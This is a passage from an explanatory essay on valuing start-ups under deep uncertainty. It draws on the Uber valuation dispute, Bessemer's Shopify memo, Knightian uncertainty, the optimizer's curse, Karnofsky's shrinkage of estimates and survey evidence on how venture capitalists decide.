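Damodaran's revaluation of Uber in September 2015 shows both effects. He now included moving and local delivery in the market, which he expected to grow from $230 billion to $618 billion in ten years, and he raised his estimate of Uber's share from 10% to 25%. His estimate of yearly spending through Uber in the tenth year rose almost ninefold. But he also expected stronger competition and costlier drivers, so he cut his estimates of the part of each fare that Uber keeps from 20% to 15% and of its operating margin from 40% to 25%. As a result, his estimate of Uber's value rose only fourfold,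 to $23.4 billion.

| | Taxi story, June 2014 | Wider-market story, July 2014 | Revised story, September 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market at the start | $100 billion | $300 billion | $230 billion |
| Yearly growth | 6% | 3% | 10.39% |
| Uber's share in year ten | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Spending through Uber in year ten | $18 billion | $161 billion | $155 billion |
| Value of Uber | $5.9 billion | $53.4 billion | $23.4 billion |

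Ten years after the first valuation, Uber (2025) reported that customers had spent $162.8 billion through it in 2024. That is nine times the taxi story's figure and almost exactly what the wider-market story implies, but the match is partly luck because the total includes deliveries, which Gurley had deliberately left out. In the last quarter of 2024, rides accounted for $22.8 billion and deliveries, mostly of restaurant meals, for $20.1 billion. At that rate, rides came to about $91 billion a year, which is five times what Damodaran first forecast for the whole company and a little over a third of the $250 billion that Gurley had argued was possible.

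Damodaran's error on profit was much smaller, because Uber's margin was far below the 40% he assumed. His first forecast put Uber's operating profit at $1.4 billion in year ten, and the company made $2.8 billion in 2024.

Uber has kept growing. Customers spent $59.8 billion through it in the third quarter of 2026 (secwatch.observer, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B*, 2026), and its market value was about $145 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.1% to $71.04 on Q3 2026 Earnings Filing*, 2026). Discounted at 12% a year, the rate Damodaran started with, that market value was worth about $36 billion in June 2014. Uber has sold many new shares since then, which reduced the 2014 investors' stake. If those sales halved it, $17 billion was about the right price.

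One outcome can't show whether 23% was too high or too low for Gurley's world. People still discuss this dispute because Uber grew, but investors have often lost money on companies they expected to enlarge a market, as Damodaran pointed out in his reply. The source of Uber's growth was also hard to foresee. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that Uber tried the extra markets its backers had talked about (car rentals, moving services and driverless cars) and then pulled back.

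Uber's value has since come to depend on driverless cars again. In *Uber Earnings*, an analyst's note from the research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) rates the uncertainty about the company's value as very high. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, increasingly enters US cities without Uber as a partner, so Uber may have to buy driverless cars itself. In 2014, Damodaran doubted that Google would leave Uber much of a driverless market.

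### Which past cases to compare with

An investor who wants something firmer than her own opinion can use a reference class, but her estimate will depend on which one she chooses. Damodaran's first post on Uber shows how much this choice can change a price. He multiplied Uber's revenue of about $300 million by the median ratio of value to revenue at similar companies. The median was 9.22 for young, publicly traded social media companies, which put Uber at $2.8 billion, and 32.14 for the largest private technology companies that had recently raised venture money, which put it at $9.6 billion. He remarked that changing the comparison companies is a simple way to skew the result.

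The choice of past cases also affects the probability assigned to a world. Gurley's past case was the mobile phone. Damodaran accepted that Amazon, Google and Netflix had redefined their markets, but pointed to the many companies that tried and failed. Both men were right about their examples, but neither had the count they needed of all the companies whose backers expected them to enlarge a market, and of how many did.

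An investor could reasonably compare the car-battery company with past attempts to open a utility's business to households, or with new energy devices for the home. Suppose that one in four of the first group spread almost everywhere, and one in twenty of the second (both figures are invented). The company is worth about $40 million if she takes the probability from the first group, and $11 million if she takes it from the second.

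In 2010 a partner at Bessemer Venture Partners had to choose comparisons for Shopify, a Canadian company whose software lets small businesses run online stores. Bessemer has since published the memo requesting approval for the deal, along with the partner's later comments, as *Shopify*. According to *Shopify*, the company was profitable and had 24 employees and nearly 10,000 customers, who paid an average of $45 a month. Bessemer planned to pay $5 million for 20%, which valued the company at $25 million.

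The partner wrote that the market was hard to size and instead listed customer numbers for older services: about 85,000 at Homestead, 55,000 at Yahoo Stores and 30,000 at eBay ProStores. Etsy, a marketplace for small sellers, had another 80,000. If all 250,000 had bought Shopify's software at $45 a month, the market would have been $135 million a year. That is far below the $1–3 billion that Pillar VC tells founders to aim for.

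The memo's case for investing in Shopify depended on two trends, stated without probabilities. Software was becoming cheap and simple enough for small businesses to buy, and selling online was spreading to small merchants. Tunguz (2024), a venture investor who passed on that round, recalls worrying about the size of the market, which was the main reason investors turned Shopify down. He now asks whether a company can create its market.

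Some of Shopify's shareholders and advisers thought it could never sell for more than about $50 million, because no other Canadian internet company had sold for a large sum by 2010. The partner was nervous enough to ask Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, for a handshake promise not to sell for $50 million or $75 million.

Within about ten years, Shopify had over a million customers, four times as many as all the services on the partner's list combined. The partner admitted that the memo's best case had been too low by a factor of more than a hundred. Stormy AI's *The Shopify Bessemer Memo*, a post on a marketing company's blog, puts that best case at $400 million and Shopify's value in 2026 at more than $130 billion.

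Bessemer's estimate was much less accurate than Damodaran's, but it did no harm because even a sale at $400 million would have been 16 times the price. A wrong estimate of market size costs an investor money only if it changes what she does. Bessemer's error could have cost it money later if it had pushed for a sale at $100 million, but Bessemer Venture Partners (2015) reported that it still held 20.2 million shares when Shopify listed on the stock market in May 2015.

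### How the scenarios are divided

A list of outcomes that stops at $400 million gives every larger outcome a probability of zero, though even very unlikely outcomes can add a lot to the expected value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a company worth $130 billion in 2026 has an expected value of $130 million, or about $14 million in 2010 at a discount rate of 15%. Before allowing for dilution from later share sales, that is more than half the value that Bessemer's price implied for all of Shopify.

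The way a list of scenarios is divided affects the estimate, even when the list is complete. Splitting the $0.2 billion car-battery market into three smaller scenarios doesn't change the average if their probabilities still add up to 60%, but in practice the probabilities often don't. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who study how people make decisions, showed in 2005 that people asked to spread probability over a list of outcomes lean towards giving each an equal share. The probability they give an outcome therefore depends on how finely the list divides the other outcomes, an effect called partition dependence.

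Suppose an investor, on reflection, gives the largest market 5%, the middle one 30% and the smallest 65%. She values the company at $11 million and should decline to invest at $15 million. Suppose also that seeing the markets in a list pulls her stated probabilities a quarter of the way towards equal probabilities. The size of the pull is invented, but Fox and Clemen found a pull in this direction.

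| List of scenarios | Stated chance of the largest market | Company's value today |
|---|---|---|
| No pull | 5% | $11 million |
| Five: the smallest market split into three | 9% | $16 million |
| Three, as before | 12% | $22 million |
| Four: the largest market split into $20 billion and $40 billion | 16% | $27 million |

She now buys in every case, but the valuations differ by $11 million depending on who listed the scenarios. The effect is large here because equal shares give such a high probability to an outcome that is both rare and enormous. Mauboussin and Callahan's advice to use about five scenarios helps avoid too narrow a range, but the value rises if the extra scenarios are at the top of the range and falls if they are at the bottom. The investor can check herself by dividing the future into scenarios in two different ways and seeing whether her probabilities for the largest market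 agree.

### Many bets on one trend

Errors in a prior would matter less if they cancelled out over many investments. They don't cancel when the investments share the prior.

Suppose an investor backs 20 ideas that each have a 10% chance of success. If the ideas are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they all succeed when one trend happens and all fail when it doesn't, and the trend has a 10% chance of happening, the chance that all of them fail is 90%. The expected number of successes is two in both cases, but in the second case the investor gets either 20 successes or none.

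Most ideas depend on a trend only partly. Let t be the probability of the trend and s the chance that each idea succeeds if the trend arrives, and suppose that all of them fail if it doesn't. The chance that n ideas all miss is then

(1 − t) + t × (1 − s)ⁿ.

If a trend has a 50% chance of happening, and each idea that depends on it has a 20% chance of succeeding if it does, any single idea still succeeds 10% of the time, but all 20 fail 51% of the time. The correlation between any two ideas is only 0.11, which can look harmless. Adding more ideas cannot bring the chance that all of them fail below 50%, because they all fail if the trend doesn't happen.

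The same thing happens to the fund from the earlier example, which buys a fifth of each of 50 companies like the car-battery company. When each company had its own market, the fund had a 36% chance of losing money and a 22% chance of owning a company that reached $12 billion. If all 50 sell into the same market, whose size is drawn once, the chance of losing money rises to 63% and the chance of owning a $12 billion company falls to 9%. The expected return is still five times the money invested, but the chance of owning a $12 billion company can't rise above 10%, however many such companies the fund buys.

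A fund can reduce this risk by backing some companies that need the trend to arrive and others that need it to fail. If the trend has a 50% chance and the 20 ideas are split evenly between the two groups, ten ideas can still succeed whatever happens, each with a 20% chance. All 20 ideas fail 11% of the time, slightly less often than if they were independent. But to build such a portfolio, an investor has to back companies that succeed only if her own view of the trend is wrong.

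## The case that the probabilities cannot be known

The investor's 10% for the largest car-battery market could be too high or too low. Some economists have made the more basic complaint that large one-off changes in the world have no probabilities, so no figure would be correct. Statisticians and decision analysts accept that her figure estimates something real, but expect it to contain so much error that the ideas she rates highest will usually disappoint her. People often confuse the two complaints, although they call for different remedies. She should stop averaging if the probabilities don't exist, but if her estimates are only noisy, she should keep averaging and correct the result.

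### Unique events

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities by where they come from. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the shape of the die. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a fire that way, but can count how many similar buildings have burned. Knight argued that a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither and can only make an estimate, because such decisions are "far too unique" for statistics to guide them.

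Knight wanted to explain why businesses earn profits. Champagne makers know roughly what share of their bottles will burst, so they add the loss to their price as an ordinary cost. Their competitors do the same, and nobody profits from bearing the danger. A business can't do this when it extends a factory, because the decision belongs to no group of cases in which losses and gains are known to balance. If the business judges well, it keeps the difference between cost and selling price. Knight called dangers with a known distribution "risk" and the rest "uncertainty."

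On this account, the investor may earn an unusual return for the same reason she lacks a reliable probability, which is that no one can look up the chance of a $30 billion market. If everyone could, rival investors would bid up the company's price until it was no longer a bargain.

John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book of the previous year. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered the weather only moderately uncertain. But he did count the price of copper in twenty years and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. About such matters, he wrote, "We simply do not know." People still have to act, he argued, so they behave as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability and added up the results.

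Keynes thought that when people cannot know the probabilities, they rely on three habits instead. They assume that the present will continue, they treat current prices as a correct summary of the future, and they copy one another. An investor shows the first habit by sizing a market from today's customers, the second by pricing a start-up at what similar start-ups fetched, and the third by investing because a famous fund has. Keynes warned that judgements with so little basis can change suddenly and violently.

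Keynes rejected the idea that ignorance justifies giving every outcome the same chance, in a passage of his book reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Keynes's General Theory, chapter 12* (2009). The result depends on which outcomes are treated as equally likely. Suppose the investor knows only that the car-battery market will be between $0.2 billion and $30 billion a year. If every dollar figure in that range is equally likely, the expected market is $15.1 billion. If every doubling is equally likely, so that a market of $0.2–0.4 billion has the same chance as one of $10–20 billion, the expected market is $5.9 billion. The company is worth $75 million under the first assumption and $29 million under the second, and she has no basis for choosing between them.

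### Small worlds

Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives a person's probabilities from her choices, but he did not think it applied everywhere. It requires her to list every way the world could turn out and what each of her actions would lead to in each case. Savage called a situation where she can do this a small world. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by his son, quotes the two proverbs Savage used to explain the limit: "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage considered it "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic entirely by the first proverb. *Making decisions in large worlds*, by the economist Ken Binmore, reports that Savage called the idea of treating every world as small "ridiculous" and "preposterous".

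A start-up investor is in a large world because her list of possible futures may leave out the one that matters. When Damodaran and Gurley argued about the size of Uber's market, for example, neither counted restaurant delivery, which later became a large part of its business.

Most economists set Knight's distinction aside. Milton Friedman, Knight's former doctoral student, rejected it altogether, and Bhidé (2023), in *Uncertainty, Justification, and Enterprise*, blames part of the neglect on economists' preference for things they can measure. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the idea in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. The title refers to situations in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Kay and King argue that an average over scenarios needs a complete list, which nobody can write for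 most large business decisions, so the average looks more precise than the knowledge behind it. They recommend that investors ask what is going on and build a coherent account of it. Conviction Narrative Theory, a psychological account of how people decide, starts from a similar premise.

The argument is stronger against some of the investor's numbers than others. Knight conceded that nothing is absolutely unique, and that anyone can group cases by accepting looser similarities. Venture investments now number in the tens of thousands, so the investor can base her 5% chance that the company succeeds on the record of similar start-ups. For her 10% chance that nearly every region will let households sell power, she has only a handful of past attempts to open utilities to competition. Knight also saw that people judge a forecaster by how often he has been right on all kinds of questions, which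 is another way to group cases. An investor's past estimates might therefore show how far to trust her next one, even if each concerned a unique event.

### The probability that a price implies

Decision theorists who follow Savage, usually called Bayesians, point out that the investor must either buy or decline, even if she believes the future is unknowable. The *break-even probability* is the probability a scenario must have for an investment to be worth its price. Buying makes sense only if the largest market is more likely than that, and declining only if it is less likely.

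Let p be the probability of the $30 billion market, and keep the $2 billion market at 30%. The expected market in billions of dollars is then

0.2 × (0.7 − p) + 2 × 0.3 + 30 × p = 0.74 + 29.8p.

Each billion dollars of expected market adds $4.94 million to the company's value today, so at a price of $15 million the break-even probability is the 7.7% found earlier, or one in 13.

This question is easier for her to answer. She may not know how to estimate the chance that regulators will open the market, yet feel sure that it is better than one in 13. If she wavers between 10% and 25%, she can buy without settling on either. Knight accepted much of this. He wrote that when a person faces a single case, there is "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty, because she expresses her opinion as odds and treats them like any other odds.

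The method fails when she also can't say whether the chance is above or below one in 13. If she has consulted colleagues and looked at past cases and can still say only that the chance is between 3% and 20%, the company could be worth anything from $8 million to $33 million.

| Price of the company | Break-even probability | Decision if the chance is 3% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.9% | Buy |
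| $10 million | 4.3% | Unsettled |
| $15 million | 7.7% | Unsettled |
| $30 million | 17.9% | Unsettled |
| $40 million | 24.7% | Decline |

Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the question, because there is more than one way to calculate it. The arithmetic mean of 3% and 20% is 11.5%, which makes the company worth $20.6 million and a clear purchase at $15 million. The geometric mean is 7.7%, which makes the company worth almost exactly its price. A cautious investor who uses the bottom of her range values the company at $8 million and declines, but the same rule would make her decline nearly every start-up that depends on a new trend.

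A Bayesian can still point out that whatever the investor decides will imply a probability above or below 7.7%, but the same would be true if she tossed a coin. The implied probability describes a decision she has already made, so it can't help her make it.

Holden Karnofsky ran into the same problem at GiveWell, an organisation he co-founded that recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), he questions the standard way to find someone's probability, which is to ask what odds they would bet at. At very long odds, he would often rather not bet in either direction. An investor who puts the probability of the largest market between 3% and 20% is in the same position at shorter odds. She would pay 2 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that market arrives, and she would sell one for 25 cents, but at 10 cents she would neither buy nor sell.

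She can still bargain, because every figure in her range favors buying at a price below $8 million. She can also follow Savage's second proverb and put off part of the decision. Suppose the founder agrees to sell half the shares now and the other half at the same price after the first region opens its market. If the device sells strongly there, and such sales are three times as likely in the largest-market world as in the others, her range for the probability of that world rises to 8–43%. The company is then worth at least $16 million, and she can buy the second half without having chosen a single probability.

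### Why the best-looking idea disappoints

Even if her valuations do estimate something and are right on average, she should expect to be disappointed when she sees many pitches and picks the one whose estimated value is furthest above its price. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

In their simplest example, a person chooses among three options that are all worth zero. Her estimates are independent, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than 1 in either direction. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so if she picks that option, she overestimates its value by an average of 0.85.

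The disappointment shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction to their paper that an error in their simulation had made it shrink too fast. When the true values are 1 apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its value by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The disappointment nearly vanishes only when the true values are about 3 apart.

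Picking the highest estimate is still the best she can do when all the estimates are equally reliable, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Her mistake is to believe the estimate itself. Gelman compares this to the winner's curse in auctions for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and so tends to lose money. For investors competing for a start-up, the danger is overestimating its value. If ten of them make independent, unbiased estimates of one company's value, the highest is too high by about one and a half times the spread of their errors on average, and the investor who made it is likely to win the deal.

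The effect is larger with more options and noisier estimates. Suppose an investor looks at 100 ideas. Most prices are about right, so the ideas' true values are on average equal to their prices, with a standard deviation of $1 million. Her estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $2 million, and both true values and errors are normally distributed. On average, the idea that looks best will seem to be worth about $5.6 million more than its price but will really be worth about $1.1 million more.

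| Spread of her errors | Average score of the best-looking idea | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.6 |

As her estimates get less accurate, her best idea looks better but is worth less. When her errors have a spread of 2, it looks like a $5.6 million bargain. If a rival then pushes the price up by $2 million, she will think she still has $3.6 million to spare, but on average she will be overpaying by about $0.9 million.

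Choosing the option with the highest estimate works even worse when some estimates are much less accurate than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charity programmes whose true effects all came from the same distribution. The errors in the estimates for half of the programmes were four times as large as for the rest. The highest estimate belonged to one of these less accurately measured programmes 93% of the time. A donor who ignored them and chose the highest estimate among the other programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall. An investor who ranks a software company with paying customers against the car-battery company by expected value alone faces the same bias toward the company she knows less about.

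### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what she would have expected before studying the idea:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average,

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²).

In the example with 100 ideas, the errors are twice as spread out as the true values, so the weight on the score is w = 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. The prior average is zero, so the score of 5.6 becomes 0.2 × 5.6 = 1.1, which is what the idea is worth on average. In titotal's simulation, w was 0.8 for the well-measured programmes and 0.2 for the others, so a poorly measured programme had to score four times as high to rank equally. With that adjustment, the donor chose a well-measured programme 90% of the time and saved more lives than with any other strategy.

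Karnofsky had reached the same formula by different reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then gave a beer a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gave it 4.70.

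Karnofsky treated estimates of a charity's effect in the same way, as one piece of evidence to average with a prior. Each gets a weight of one divided by the square of its spread. If the prior has an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and someone estimates a value of X with an error that also has a spread of X, the adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 counts as 0.5, an estimate of 10 as 0.1 and an estimate of 100 as 0.01. On these assumptions, if a founder's market estimate is ten times larger only because the founder guessed more boldly, the investor should value the company less.

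Shrinking requires a prior, however, and the investor may have no better grounds for choosing one than she had for her original probabilities. She sees only her 100 scores, whose spread is about 2.2, and she can't tell from them whether the true values have a spread of 1 and the errors a spread of 2, or the other way round. Her best idea scores about 5.6 in both cases, but its expected true value is 1.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second.

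Karnofsky accepted that a prior needs a reference class and that "reference classes are debatable". He asked whether he should compare a deworming charity, which treats children for parasites, with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. David Barry, a reader, showed how much this choice affects the result. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that the charity was in the best 5%. A typical charity then costs about $4,500 per life saved if most charities' costs per life vary over a 10,000-fold range, but $260 if they vary over a tenfold range.

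Karnofsky set the prior by gut feeling because he thought it draws on more experience than he could write down. He admitted that this can become an excuse for believing what one wants. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now runs Anthropic, defended the approach in a comment. He thought expected value was a good goal, but that people who write down every probability and payoff often do worse than those who use rules of thumb.

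The shape of the prior matters as well as its spread. Replying to Karnofsky, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but argued that a bell curve doesn't suit the most extreme cases. Venture returns are such a case because they roughly follow a power law. An investor with a bell-curve prior will dismiss nearly every claim of a 100x return, including the true ones.

Stanford's Bay Area figures illustrate the effect of a better prior. Of the seed investments he counted, 0.9% returned 50x or more. Suppose an investor's research leads her to pick 60% of these outliers and 5% of the other companies (both rates are invented). Only about one in ten of her picks is then an outlier, but if the outliers return 100x, she makes almost ten times her money across all her picks. She should therefore invest even though she strongly doubts each pitch, provided that her research really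 makes her twelve times as likely to pick an outlier as an ordinary company.

The formula also misses errors that all the estimates share, such as those from an over-optimistic view of electric cars, because comparing the companies with one another won't reveal them.

Coverage Critic (2019), a critique of Karnofsky's approach, calls this kind of correction a "wrong-way reduction" because it replaces a hard problem with a harder one. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse and relies on close scrutiny of each charity to limit the damage. GiveWell does discount particular findings. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

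### One start-up, three estimates

An investor who distrusts her scenarios can combine them with other ways of valuing the company. Karnofsky's argument for this starts with two bets that each pay $100. One pays if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays if a company he knows little about goes public, and he lowers his estimate of that chance from 60% to 50% to be cautious. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but he would rely much more on the estimate for the coin, because other evidence could easily overturn the one for the company.

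He applied this to an imaginary start-up in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014). Bob wants to build a new operating system for smartphones and asks his friends for $10,000 in exchange for 10% of the company. Alice considers putting in $1,000 and values that stake in three ways.

- If Bob succeeds, the company could be worth $20 billion. Alice guesses that the chance is one in 10,000, which makes her 1% worth $20,000. But she could imagine a chance of one in 10 million, which makes it worth $20, or one in ten, which makes it worth $20 million.
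- People who invest casually in young companies, as Alice would, have earned about 1.3 times their money in three and a half years. Over five years, that turns $1,000 into $1,454. She thinks this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.
- Two friends whom Bob also asked for money advise against it. One of them expects to lose half, which makes the stake worth $500, and Alice again allows for a factor of ten either way.

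The plain average of the three values is about $7,300, almost all of it from the first. Karnofsky gave the less certain values less weight. Alice can do this roughly with the earlier rule, which weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its spread. In factors of ten, the first estimate has a spread of 3 and the others have spreads of 1, so the weights are 1/9, 1 and 1, and the first gets only 5% of the total. Averaging the values with these weights, also in factors of ten, gives about $1,000. Karnofsky's more careful calculation gives a median of $960.

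Raising the first estimate hardly changes the result if its uncertainty rises too. When Karnofsky increased it from $20,000 to a 1 followed by 50 zeros and made it correspondingly more uncertain, the combined median fell to $896. When he instead made Alice 80% sure that the first method would give at least $10,000, the median rose to $6,569. Better evidence for Bob's chances would therefore persuade her far more than a larger market would.

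The three estimates are less independent than the calculation assumes. Alice's friends may have been thinking of the same record of casual investors that she used, in which case she has counted it twice. Karnofsky also reports medians, because the averages of such lopsided distributions are unrealistically high. But an investor with many small stakes earns the average, so a median of $960 is not a reason for Alice to keep her $1,000. To find the average, she would have to know how likely the largest values are, and her evidence on those is the weakest.

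## The case that investors match ideas to stories they already hold

Alice compared three estimates before deciding what to do with $1,000, but some professional investors put millions of dollars into a young company without making any. In *story-based decision-making*, bhauth (2024) argues that they often rely on stories instead, using "story" in almost the same sense as the story of a film.

The post appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. Its pseudonymous writer, bhauth, had presented technical projects to executives and early-stage investors. A few times, bhauth laid out the main plan, named the point where it was most likely to fail and described a fallback for that part, and the listeners responded with "visible disgust". This confused bhauth, since investors know that young companies often have to change course.

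A scene from *Star Wars* later suggested an explanation to bhauth, who thinks many investors listen to business plans as a film audience would. In the scene, rebel pilots are preparing to destroy the Death Star, an enemy space station. Suppose the officer briefing them covered everything that could go wrong with the torpedo attack, then the secondary targets, then a plan for retreating with few casualties. A military planner would approve, but anyone who has seen enough films would expect the attack to fail.

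### The battery pitch

On a call about a new battery chemistry, bhauth wanted to discuss the technology, but the venture investor said it didn't matter much to investing. bhauth objected that a competent technical check would have kept the Japanese group SoftBank from losing money on the office-rental company WeWork. The investor defended SoftBank's approach, though bhauth notes that it later ran into trouble at SoftBank's Vision Fund.

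The investor then asked for a "growth story". bhauth proposed raising some money, proving the technology, raising more, demonstrating a production line, and then either manufacturing at scale or selling the company to a carmaker. "That sucks," said the investor, who advised never telling a venture firm that you might sell your startup to a big company or need more money. The investor added that subscription software had better growth stories, though software itself wasn't the attraction. bhauth decided that the word "story" should be taken literally, and gave examples of pitches that work because they fit a belief the investor already has.

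| Pitch | What the investor already believes |
|---|---|
| Sell tools to AI start-ups | In a gold rush, the people selling shovels do well |
| Turn carbon dioxide from the air into valuable products | Technological progress will solve global warming, so something like this must work |
| Build nuclear power with a Silicon Valley attitude | Nuclear power ought to be very cheap |
| Manufacture things in orbit | "Space is the future" |
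| Anything that follows the investor's favourite rule | The rule worked before, and that wasn't luck |

bhauth sees the same habit in how investors judge founders. Start-ups' web pages introduce their founders like the cast of a television series, and some investors look for stock characters such as the recent MIT graduate or the former SpaceX engineer.

The case rests on a few conversations, only one of which the post describes in detail. bhauth doesn't count how many pitches of each kind raised money, or how many well-argued pitches without an appealing story did. One reader commented that people hear fun stories from their friends more often than they hear numbers, and tales of absurd meetings with investors must spread the same way.

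Parts of the battery call also have a simpler explanation. Venture funds depend on a few companies selling for enormous sums, so a founder who plans to sell to a carmaker is limiting the fund's return. Bessemer's partner feared the same limit with Shopify. Software has better growth stories partly because it has better margins. *How to Prove Your Market Is “Big Enough” to VCs*, by the venture firm NextView, explains that high-margin companies can sell for more than ten times their yearly revenue, while low-margin companies need far more revenue to reach the same value. An investor who asks for a growth story may be asking for the result of a calculation like the one in the car-battery example.

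Readers also doubted the film comparison. One argued that films leave out the backup plan to make the audience nervous, and that the characters often call the mission nearly impossible. Another pointed out that pilots need their fallback plans before the battle, while a founder has months to make new ones. The same reader thought even very intelligent listeners lose track of a plan with many branches, so a pitch should spend most of its time on the main plan. bhauth replied that the reasoning in such a pitch can't be a real analysis anyway, because it has to fit what the listeners already think.

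A third reader cited Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*, in which entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk openly gave their companies low odds of success and still raised money. bhauth, who hadn't read it, suspected that most of these founders had revealed their doubts only afterwards. Jeff Bezos did tell some early investors in Amazon, his parents, that they had a 70% chance of losing everything.

### From a match to a decision

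The behaviour that bhauth describes can be broken into four steps:

1. The investor already holds a story, such as that homes will become small power stations.
2. She hears few pitches that have anything to do with it.
3. When one fits, it stands out from the rest.
4. She treats the fit as evidence that the company is a good investment.

By the end she knows that the company fits the future she expects, but she hasn't estimated the three probabilities she needs to value it: that electric cars become common, that regulators then open nearly every region, and that the company succeeds. Using the earlier figures of 40%, 25% and 5%, the $12 billion sale that the story brings to mind has a 0.5% chance.

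If she treats the story as certain, the first two probabilities become 100%, and she values the company at $148 million today instead of $18.4 million. Her colleague, who is just as sure that the utilities will win, values it at $1 million. At a price of $15 million, she buys and he declines. Her decision agrees with the probability-weighted average only because the price is low. She would also buy at $100 million, more than five times its value on her original probabilities.

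The company's own chance of success is also easy to overlook. Altos Ventures' *Why Big, Why Now, Why You?*, written by an investor who has heard thousands of pitches, assumes that dozens of capable teams are pursuing every great market. If 20 equally good teams pursue a market and one wins, each has a 5% chance. An investor who has met only one of the 20 can easily go from believing that somebody will build the product to believing that this team will.

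Investors also have to estimate the probability that the timing is right. The same Altos investor started a social bookmarking company in 2000, with a strong team and leading venture firms behind it. The company was too early, and others later succeeded with almost identical services. Someone who had backed it because they expected people to share links online would have been right about that but still lost the money.

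A company's fit with an investor's story can be evidence that the company is worth buying. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often good companies fit the story than bad ones do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of the companies an investor hears about are worth buying, that half of those fit her story, and that a quarter of the others do. A fit then doubles the odds, and the chance that the company is worth buying rises to about 4%. That may justify a meeting, but about 24 out of 25 companies that fit are still bad investments.

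### What venture investors report doing

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016, and later interviewed 29. The firms managed 63% of US venture money. Successful firms are probably over-represented, because the researchers recruited heavily among graduates of leading business schools. The table gives the percentage of firms in each group.

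| | All firms | Early-stage firms | Late-stage firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the team as the most important factor | 47% | 53% | 39% |
| Rank the market as the most important factor | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Often make gut decisions | 44% | 48% | 37% |
| Make no cash-flow forecast | 20% | 31% | 7% |
| Use no financial measure at all | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Use net present value | 22% | 12% | 21% |

Net present value, the discounted sum of a company's expected cash flows, is the survey's closest match to the valuation of the car-battery company. Only a minority of firms use it, and the firms that invest earliest, which know least about future revenue, use it least. But most firms, including more than two-thirds of the early-stage ones, make some kind of forecast, so only some investors decide without numbers.

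Some investors skip forecasts with reason, since by investors' own account only 28% of the companies they back meet their projections. Many firms instead require a minimum multiple of the money they invest, which averages 7.5x among early-stage firms that use one. This minimum can stand in for an estimate of a company's chance of success. If the 26% of early-stage companies that meet their projections returned 7.5x and the rest returned nothing, the firm would nearly double its money. But the rule is crude because it implies the same chance of success for every company, and 23% of firms don't adjust their requirement for risk or anything else.

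The answers about teams are harder to interpret, because an investor who judges ability well and one who likes former SpaceX engineers would both rank the team first. Investors mentioned ability more than any other quality in founders, followed by industry experience. Gompers and colleagues did not ask about stories or beliefs about the future, so the survey can't show how often investors match ideas to stories in the way bhauth describes.

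Figures on how firms choose investments give some support to the second step, in which the investor hears few relevant pitches. For each investment it makes, the average firm considers about 100 companies, meets the managers of 28, discusses ten among its partners and investigates about five in depth. If one pitch in 100 fits a given story, the firm hears only one such pitch for every investment it makes, and has nothing similar to compare it with. Matching could also affect the most decisions at the start, because nearly three-quarters of the companies drop out before anyone meets their managers.

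Only 11% of firms analyse their past investments quantitatively, which makes it hard for the others to tell a good rule from a lucky one. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, found that luck can look like skill for a long time. Each additional stock-market listing among a venture firm's first ten investments predicts a listing rate up to 8% higher on its later ones. But the early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and firms that did this once were no better at doing it again. Early success did lead firms to invest in later funding rounds and with larger groups of investors. An investor with a favourite rule could therefore keep succeeding for reasons unrelated to the rule.

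The survey is more than ten years old, and venture firms have since begun using AI tools to find and check companies, although people still make the final decisions.

### What investors write about trends

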